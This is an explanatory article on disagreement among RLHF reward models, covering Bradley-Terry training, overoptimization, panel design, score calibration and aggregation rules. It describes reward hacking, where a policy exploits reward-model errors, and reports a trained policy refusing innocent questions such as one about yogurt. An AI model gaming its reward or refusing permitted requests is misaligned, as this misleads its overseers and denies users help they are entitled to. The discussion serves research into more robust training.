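# Disagreement among reward models in AI training: combining scores, handling outliers and detecting faulty models

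## What reward models are and why their scores diverge

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate that response. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants and other language models because human graders are too slow and expensive to judge every response produced during training. The graders judge a sample, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

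Some developers train a panel of several reward models and run all of them on the same responses. The models often give one response quite different scores. The right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause, which depends on how the models learned to score responses.

### Learning a score from pairs

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. The developer replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues did this with small models from the open Pythia family and got reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

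The training data consist of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Few people could say whether a summary deserves 6.3 or 7.1, but most can say which of two summaries they would rather have. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

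Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give exactly one half. Training then adjusts the network to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a clear summary and 0.5 to a muddled one. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 82%, that a person prefers the clear summary. If the annotator chose the clear summary, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the muddled one, the loss is about 1.70, and training narrows the gap with a gradient about 4.5 times as large.

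The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as any other pair with a difference of 1.5, so the data doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. This isn't a problem when there is only one reward model.

### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but the returned responses have a different distribution from its raw output. The shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. It grows slowly with n. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 responses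 per prompt and reached a divergence of 8.4.

In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = r(response) − β × ln(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

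With β at 0.1, a response that is 150 times as probable as it was at the start loses about half a point. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to what the starting model would plausibly have written, which tends to be closer to the text that annotators compared.

### Overoptimization and the gold model

Both methods search for responses with high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the search will favor long answers. Exploiting scoring errors in this way is called reward hacking. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

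Measuring overoptimization requires some measure of true quality, and collecting large numbers of human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those labels, and the rest were held back for testing. The policy was then optimized against a proxy, and the gold model scored the result.

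The gold score rose at first and later fell. As a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, it followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. Here α measures the early gain and β (unrelated to the penalty coefficient above) measures how quickly errors reduce it. Best-of-n therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

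Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy settled sooner, but its gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this could depend on their settings. When Coste and colleagues optimized a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty's coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this significantly lowered the policy's gold score.

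Researchers still use the gold-model method, now with bigger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 units of useful divergence.

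A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, though. It can show when a policy exploits differences between the proxy and gold models, but if both overrate the same bad response, that response will look like a success in the experiment.

### Why two models disagree

Reward models in a panel can give different scores for four reasons: they use different scales, they had too little training data to determine the scores on unfamiliar text, people value different things, or some of the models are faulty.

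Of these causes, a difference in scale is probably the easiest to mistake for real disagreement. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores the absolute level of scores, so one model's scores for a prompt may centre on 0 and another's on 5. The spread can differ too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares models trained on hard labels, which record only the winner of each pair, with models trained on soft labels, which also record how divided the annotators were. The models trained on soft labels gave the two responses closer scores. Two reward models could therefore rank every response identically and still give very different scores. For this reason, *DARC* (2026), which describes a method for choosing among responses when scorers disagree, rescales each model's scores within each prompt before combining them.

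### Scores that the data leave open

The more troubling cause of divergence is that preference data cover only a small region of possible text. Competent reward models behave similarly within that region because the comparisons constrain them, but the same training data are compatible with very different scores outside it. Statisticians call this underspecification. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research, provides the foundational evidence for it in reward models.

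To isolate the effect of chance, the team pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. The team then fine-tuned every copy five times per task with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing the next turn in a dialogue with an assistant (Helpfulness), and summarizing news articles faithfully (XSum/NLI). The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preference pairs. Those for XSum/NLI learned from labels on single examples, so their training did not use the Bradley-Terry formula.

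The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, so a developer would have no reason to choose one over another on accuracy alone. At the largest model size, mean accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 points), 69.2% on Helpfulness (0.6) and 91.3% on XSum/NLI (0.5).

Eisenstein and colleagues got a different result when they used each reward model in a pair to pick the best of the same 16 responses and counted how often the two picks matched.

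| Task and model size | Accuracy on familiar data | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

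Models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time in every row, though they still agreed much more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance. Larger models were more accurate but did not reliably agree more. Among models with shared pretraining, agreement fell with size on both tasks. Among models with different pretraining, it rose by three points from the smallest size to the largest on Helpfulness and fell by almost five on TL;DR.

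A different pick need not be a bad one, since the top two of 16 responses may be about equally good. The scores themselves help here. On TL;DR at the largest size, a model that picked the best of 64 summaries raised its own average score from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored those picks at 2.63 on average, and models with a different pretraining at 2.35. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the maximum always favours lucky errors. But about a quarter of the apparent gain vanished under a differently pretrained scorer, against about a ninth under one with shared pretraining, and that contrast points to pretraining as a source of error in its own right. (It also bears on whether a panel should vary its pretraining or only its fine-tuning.)

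Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement among reward models. Every 2,000 steps of training on TL;DR, the team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower throughout for models with different pretraining. This is expected from underspecification, because training moves the policy toward text that annotators never compared, where each reward model extrapolates differently.

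In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) used ten reward models, trained identically on the same preference data, to score one response. The prompt asked who created Superman, and the response named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster. The ten scores varied widely, even though the question is uncontroversial. Across four public test sets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2-point gap between two responses implies an 88% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

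The ten "models" were ten output layers on one shared, frozen network, trained on roughly 50,000 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about ten complete training runs. Some of the spread could also be a constant offset for each prompt, which would cancel when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Banerjee and Gopalan checked for this by measuring the difference in score between the accepted and rejected responses, and the models still disagreed. In a follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated how such noise affects a policy. With three possible responses and noisy reward estimates, a policy that relied on the estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than one that chose at random.

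### What newer work has changed

Newer experiments confirm that pretraining affects reward models and show that the effect can have a predictable direction. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten leading open reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, which could contain up to 256,000 tokens. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer, and the team rejected the assumption that reward models are interchangeable.

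The reward models split according to their underlying language model. Those built on Google's Gemma tended to rank "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest, even though it shared a developer and preference data with a Gemma-based model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The gap reappeared, and adding preference data did not easily remove it. The researchers traced the gap to the word probabilities of the original language models. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom", relative to "Love", than the Gemma model did.

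One-word answers are an unusual test because reward models mostly score whole paragraphs, and the effect may well be smaller on ordinary responses. Still, the result changes how to interpret a score that differs from the rest. In Eisenstein's experiment, the pretraining runs differed by random seed, so nobody could predict which way a model's scores would lean. On a panel of four Llama-based models and one Gemma-based model, the Gemma-based model's scores could regularly differ from the others in the same direction without the model being faulty.

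The dissent might even look like a moral disagreement, when no group of annotators ever expressed it.

### Values and faults

Reward models' scores also diverge because people really do disagree on moral and practical questions. Human annotators agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons, according to the studies that Coste and colleagues cite. Reward models trained on judgments from different groups of people, or under different instructions, will reproduce some of that disagreement, and more data from each group would make it clearer.

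Pooling all annotators' choices into one reward model hides their disagreements. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a pooled model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems a little too strong, since soft labels do shrink the gap between two responses' scores when annotators split. But a small gap can mean either that each half of the annotators strongly prefers a different response or that everyone finds the two about equally good.

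The remaining cause is faults, which include software errors, bad training signals, and scores that track some feature unrelated to quality. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example from training policies to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, with a separate reward model for each. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, the policies began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, but a second harmlessness model, kept out of training, penalized them.

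A single reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses when they are reworded, even if the rewording preserves their meaning and would not change a person's preference between them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies this fault. Two models that have it can disagree about a response merely because of its phrasing.

### One model against the rest

Suppose five reward models score a response on a common scale. Four of them, all well tested, roughly agree, giving it 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The fifth gives it −2.5. The mean is 0.34, the median is 1.0 and the minimum is −2.5, so whether training encourages or suppresses the response depends only on which formula is used to combine the scores.

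When four reward models agree and a fifth differs, the four can still be wrong. In the yogurt case, the model that disagreed was right, and if it had been combined with four copies of the faulty one, a majority vote would have kept rewarding refusals. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which compares a new reward model based on written rubrics with several established ones, cautions that closer agreement with existing reward models is not necessarily desirable. Following the fifth model is also risky, because a model with a broken input format could then block good responses throughout a training run.

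No one can tell from the scores alone why one model gave the response −2.5. The cause could be a bug, a bias inherited from pretraining, a different set of annotators, or a flaw in the response that the other four models missed. The pipeline still has to assign the response a reward, usually before anyone has investigated, so its designers need to decide what that reward should be and what evidence should change it later.

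## Choosing the models and putting their scores on one scale

Whether a score is an outlier depends on which other models are on the panel. If four of five reward models are near-copies of one another, they will agree whether or not they are right, and the fifth will stand out. The scores also need to be on a common scale, because otherwise a score can be an outlier only because its model uses a different scale, whatever the response.

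### Ways to build a panel

The panel that needs the least compute consists of several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. The shared network does most of the computation and runs only once, so five heads take about as much compute to run as one. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten reward models were heads on a shared network.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the layers of a frozen network. Five adapters take up little storage, but each one changes the network's internal calculations, so scoring a response with all five requires running the whole network five times.

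Developers can also fine-tune five complete copies of one pretrained model with different random seeds, or give each copy a different sample of the human comparisons. They usually draw these samples by bootstrapping, which picks pairs at random with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. The most thorough option is to vary the pretraining, by repeating it with new seeds or by starting from models of different families, such as Llama and Gemma.

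| What differs among five models | Training | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | One network, five small heads | About one run of the network |
| LoRA adapter | Five fine-tuning runs with few trainable weights | Five runs |
| Fine-tuning seed | Five full fine-tuning runs | Five runs |
| Sample of training data | Five full fine-tuning runs, plus any new labels | Five runs |
| Pretraining seed | Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs | Five runs |
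| Model family | Five fine-tuning runs on existing models | Five runs, at different model sizes |

Eisenstein and colleagues describe panels whose members have different pretraining seeds as expensive to train but give no figure. They released their 15 pretrained T5 models, so others can avoid that expense, though the largest has only 3 billion parameters. Mixing model families also avoids it, because other developers have already paid for the pretraining. However, the members may then have predictable biases, as the "Love" and "Freedom" experiments showed.

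The evidence on bootstrapped panels is limited and rather discouraging. Gleave and Irving built one in 2022 and used its disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that this worked no better than choosing at random, and that the panel's disagreement was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to the members all starting from the same language model.

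### What the extra diversity is worth

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the two seed-based options. They built panels of five from their 25 reward models, averaged each panel's scores, and used the average to pick the best of 64 summaries (TL;DR) or the best of 32 replies (Helpfulness). A larger T5 reward model compared each pick with an ordinary response from the starting policy. The table gives the share of prompts on which the pick won.

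| Task and model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of panel beat the single model in every row, and panels with different pretraining always beat panels with different fine-tuning. On TL;DR at the largest size, a panel of five fine-tuning seeds scored 2 points above the single model's 85.3%, and varying the pretraining added another 2.7 points.

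In the same table, five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters between them, won 85.0% of the time on TL;DR, about the same as one model with 3 billion. On Helpfulness the five smaller models did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%. A developer with a fixed budget for scoring might therefore get picks about as good from one bigger model, but would then have no disagreement between scores to warn of unfamiliar text.

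The T5 model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the panels, so it may have shared their mistakes. The team therefore repeated the comparison at the largest size with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. Both kinds of panel still clearly beat single models. The advantage of panels that varied the pretraining seed over those that varied only the fine-tuning seed was statistically significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

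The results were less consistent in reinforcement learning. With the weakest KL penalty on TL;DR, policies trained with the 770-million-parameter panels scored 2.04 with different pretraining and 1.56 with different fine-tuning, against 1.43 for a single model. At 3 billion parameters, the two panels scored almost the same (2.37 and 2.36), well above the single model's 1.73. These policies had moved different distances from their starting point, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Across penalty strengths, the team found that panels with different pretraining gave the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

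### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Few developers will pretrain five models just to get a panel. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four methods that need less compute and that each give a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. Two were panels, one of small heads on a frozen network and one of LoRA adapters. The third used dropout, switching off random parts of a single network and measuring how much the score changed. The fourth fitted one linear head and calculated how far the training data determined its weights.

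The study trained these on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known winners. Each method turned its uncertainty into an interval around every score. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses did not overlap. Methods gained points for confident correct predictions and lost points for confident wrong ones.

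No method was consistently best, and the starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head did best in most settings, but the panel of heads did better on one dataset. Both methods rely on a frozen network, and they did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. When the network was a general-purpose language model, LoRA and dropout did better than both. LoRA and dropout needed more computation, so the study tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, compared with up to 32 billion for the other two methods.

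Starting every head from the same strong reward model makes each head more accurate, but they all inherit that model's mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates on fixed pairs and did not train any policy against them, so its ranking can't show which method would best limit reward hacking.

### How many models a panel is really worth

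Averaging the scores of five reward models would cancel much of the error if their errors were unrelated, but none of it if their errors were identical. Most panels fall between these extremes, and a short calculation shows where a given panel falls.

Suppose each of J models gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error. The errors have variance σ², and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The error in the panel's mean score then has variance

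σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

With unrelated errors (r = 0) this is σ²/J, the familiar gain from averaging J measurements. The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give the same variance:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for neighbours' tendency to give similar answers. With r = 0.5, five models count as 1.67 independent ones and ten count as 1.82. The total can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case, however many models are added. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding models. Five models with r = 0.3 count as 2.27, more than any number of models with r = 0.5.

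Here r is the correlation between the models' errors, which can differ greatly from the correlation between their scores. Two excellent reward models would give nearly identical scores because both were right, even if their errors were unrelated. Estimating r therefore requires an anchor, meaning evidence of quality from outside the panel, such as human judgements or checkable answers.

A high effective number also doesn't guarantee a good panel. For example, four models with error variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors count as 1.6 models, and their mean has an error variance of 0.625. Adding a fifth model whose errors are unrelated to the others' but three times as large raises the models' average error variance to 2.6 and the error variance of their mean to 0.76. When models differ in quality, the effective number is the average variance divided by the variance of the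 mean. That gives 3.4 here, so the panel looks about twice as diverse even though its mean has become less accurate.

### Measured values

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number for four open reward models, two built on a small language model called DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It was 1.56 on responses from one small policy and 1.49 on responses from another, which corresponds to an average error correlation a little above 0.5. For pairs of DeBERTa models, it was only 1.09 to 1.16.

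These figures may be too low. The audit measured errors against a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, because nobody had labelled the true quality of the responses. It subtracted that model's score from every panel member's score, so any mistake by the reference model looks like an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab proved that such noise in the reference scores raises the apparent correlation even when the members' real errors are unrelated.

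Even a panel with a low effective number can help. A separate test used school mathematics problems, with an exact answer check in place of the reference model. Five reward models each scored 32 attempts per problem by a weak policy. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only about 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, so this is one narrow case.

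A larger study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), tested LLM judges, which are general chat models given written instructions to rate or compare responses. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from their most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 judges with uncorrelated errors. Five of the judges were equivalent to 1.96, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

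The figure was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which is closer to what a reward model does. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the figure on the original questions to 1.94.

Question difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of annotator disagreement, the correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06.

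Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three pairs with the highest correlations were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93. The difference between same-family and different-family pairs was about twice as large on RewardBench, but still modest.

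The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the first set of questions, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On the other three sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, a developer needs labelled data to identify the best judge.

*Nine Judges* is consistent with Eisenstein's finding that pretraining matters. Eisenstein's models shared their fine-tuning data and had few other differences, and varying their pretraining made them somewhat less alike. Kohli's judges were commercial and open chat models with unknown overlap in their training, and they answered classification questions instead of producing reward scores. Both results suggest that different origins are weak evidence that models are independent.

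Models with different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On criteria graded along a scale, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal cut-offs, because the second judge was mostly wrong on the same cases.

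A sensible way to choose members is therefore to collect more candidates than the panel needs, score a labelled sample with all of them, and measure their accuracy and how strongly their errors correlate. A weaker model can be worth including if it is right where the others fail. Kohli's figures suggest stopping at about five models, since the last four judges added only 0.22 to the effective number.

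### The constant that training leaves free

The chosen models' raw scores can't be combined safely. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change the loss. This constant can differ between prompts as well as between models. One model might score every response 5 points high on a cooking question and 12 points low on a legal one. Subtracting each model's overall average from its scores won't remove these prompt-specific shifts.

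The problem doesn't affect the mean much. The models' constants average to a single number, which shifts the scores of all responses to the prompt equally and so doesn't change their order.

The median and minimum fail when each model adds its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose that for one prompt the five models have constants of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, while real differences between responses are about 1 point. The lowest score then always comes from the first model and the middle score always from the third. Each rule therefore uses only one model's scores for that prompt, and could use a different model's for the next. Eisenstein and colleagues call both rules meaningless in this situation. The constants also distort the variance, which mixes their spread with real disagreement about the response.

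Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

The new term is zero when the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides. For a pair scored 102.0 and 100.5, the first term is about 0.20 and the new term, with the team's η of 0.01, is about 410. Scores of 0.75 and −0.75 have the same difference and so the same first term, but their new term is zero. Training therefore moves the scores toward zero without changing the gap between them. *RewardUQ* trained its heads and adapters with the same term and called it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

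The team's XSum/NLI models did not need this correction, because labels on single examples fix the level of the scores.

The extra term centres the scores on training prompts, but the scores may still drift on unfamiliar ones. It also can't centre the scores of a reward model that someone else has already trained.

### Calibrating on held-out responses

Scores from finished models have to be corrected after training. Afrin and Shihab convert each raw score s to (s − μ)/τ, where μ is the model's typical score and τ its typical spread. They estimate both on data that wasn't used in training, in the search for high-scoring responses or in the final evaluation. Excluding training data matters because a reward model usually fits its training pairs more closely than new ones, which makes its score gaps on the training pairs too wide.

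They also warn that using a single μ for each model leaves the prompt constants in place. To remove them, the developer samples some reference responses to each prompt from the starting policy, has every model score the same ones, and subtracts each model's average for that prompt. If a model's scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, then 20 reference responses give its constant to within about 0.2. This requires extra scoring, but the developer can do it once before training begins. The references should stay fixed after that, because re-estimating the constant from the policy's latest responses would cancel any general improvement in its scores.

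The developer should remove the prompt constants before measuring the spread of each model's scores. Suppose two models separate the responses to a prompt equally well, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the first also has prompt constants with a standard deviation of 3. Across all prompts, the first model's scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Dividing by that figure would shrink its differences between responses to the same prompt to less than a third of the other model's, and it would have little influence on the mean.

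Giving every model's scores the same spread can also be a mistake, because it amplifies the noise in a model that barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. If labelled comparisons are available, it is better to use them to set each model's scale. For example, if people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when a model's scores differ by 2 points, dividing that model's scores by 2 makes them fit the Bradley-Terry formula, because σ(1) is about 0.73. With this method, a model whose scores barely predict people's choices gets small score differences.

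Converting scores to ranks removes both the constant and the scale, but it also treats a trivial gap between scores the same as a huge one. Afrin and Shihab point out that ranks alone don't justify adding up different models' scores.

### Measuring agreement within a prompt

Correlating two models' scores over a large set of responses can be a badly misleading check of calibration, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. Two models can agree on which prompts get high scores and still disagree on which response to a prompt is best, and only the choice of response affects training.

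*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels supplied with the data. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels reduced the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

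The lower figure better reflected GPT-5's performance in practice. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave equal scores in two-thirds of the comparisons.

Five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts all showed the same gap:

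| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg also recalibrated each judge with a curve that could stretch or compress its scores but never reverse their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged, as expected, because the response each judge scores highest stays the same. Such a curve can matter in a panel because it changes how much each model affects the combined score, but a higher overall correlation is still not evidence that the panel chooses better responses.

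The choice of test responses can also distort the result. Including deliberately unhelpful responses raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating responses of similar quality. A policy in training mostly produces such similar responses, so those are the ones to test on.

These experiments compared individual judges with reference labels and did not involve a panel or any training, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing two reward models. A developer who wants to know whether they agree, or to estimate r in the effective-number formula, should subtract each model's average score on each prompt before calculating any correlation.

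### Five models and three responses

In this example, five reward models (A to E) score three responses (y1, y2 and y3) to one prompt. The table shows the models' calibrated scores and D's raw scores.

| Response | A | B | C | D (raw) | D (calibrated) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| y2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| y3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

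Before calibration, D gives every response more than 5 points, while A, B and C never give more than 1. D also averaged 5 on a set of reference responses to this prompt, while the other four models averaged about 0. Subtracting 5 from D's scores brings them into line with those of A, B and C on all three responses. For y1, the variance of the five scores falls from 4.0 to 0.004. An automatic filter for extreme scores, applied before calibration, would probably have thrown D out.

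Estimating the constants from the three responses would have been a mistake, because E's score of 4.0 for y2 raises its average over them to 1.1. Subtracting that average would change E's score for y1 to −0.3, while the other four models' scores for y1, centred in the same way, would be between 0.03 and 0.2. E would then seem to disagree with the other models about y1, the only response on which it agrees with them.

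E remains an outlier after calibration. It scores y2 about 3.7 points above the other models and y3 about 2.5 points below them, so adding a single constant to its scores can't correct both differences. Rescaling can't help either, because E ranks the three responses in the opposite order from A, B, C and D.

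## Combining several scores into one reward

Training needs one reward for each response, so a developer with a panel has to choose an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the panel's scores into a single number. The choice hardly matters when the models agree. Among models A to E, however, E disagrees with the other four about two of the three responses, and each response gets the highest reward under at least one common rule.

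### Five rules

Suppose k models give a response the calibrated scores r1, r2, …, rk. The simplest rule is the mean:

reward = (r1 + r2 + … + rk) / k

Averaging uses every score and cancels errors that differ from model to model, but one extreme score can move the mean by any amount unless the developer clips or discards it first. Coste and colleagues point out that if a single model overrates a response, the policy can exploit that error through the mean even when the other models are accurate.

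The median is the middle score when the scores are in order. On a panel of five, two models can fail completely and the median will still lie within the range of the other three models' scores. But if the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of five scores has an error variance about 43% larger than the mean's. The median also gives almost no weight to a single model that disagrees with the rest, even when that model is right.

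The minimum, or worst-case rule, uses the lowest score on the panel. Training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the errors it exploits are overestimates. If at least one model doesn't overrate a bad response, the minimum won't overrate it either. The rule has no settings to tune, but one mistaken low score is enough to set the reward. Suppose each of five models has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a good response a very low score. The minimum will then be wrong for about 23% of good responses, and this percentage rises as more models are added.

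The other two rules start from the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − standard deviation

reward = mean − λ × variance

Coste and colleagues use the name "uncertainty-weighted optimization" for the version with the variance. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Both rules assume that models disagree most about text unlike their training data, where their scores are least reliable. The variance penalty is light for small disagreements and heavy for large ones because it squares the distances from the mean. The squaring also means that a given λ suits only one scale, since doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance.

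The table applies all five rules to the calibrated scores from models A to E, with λ at 0.5.

| Rule | y1 | y2 | y3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.800 | 1.040 | 0.460 | y2 |
| Median | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.900 | y3 |
| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.200 | −1.500 | y1 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.737 | −0.441 | −0.521 | y1 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.798 | −0.057 | −0.021 | y1 |

Each choice makes a different assumption about E. Taking the mean assumes that E is as reliable as any other model. The other four models give y2 an average score of only 0.3, but E's score of 4.0 raises the mean enough for y2 to win.

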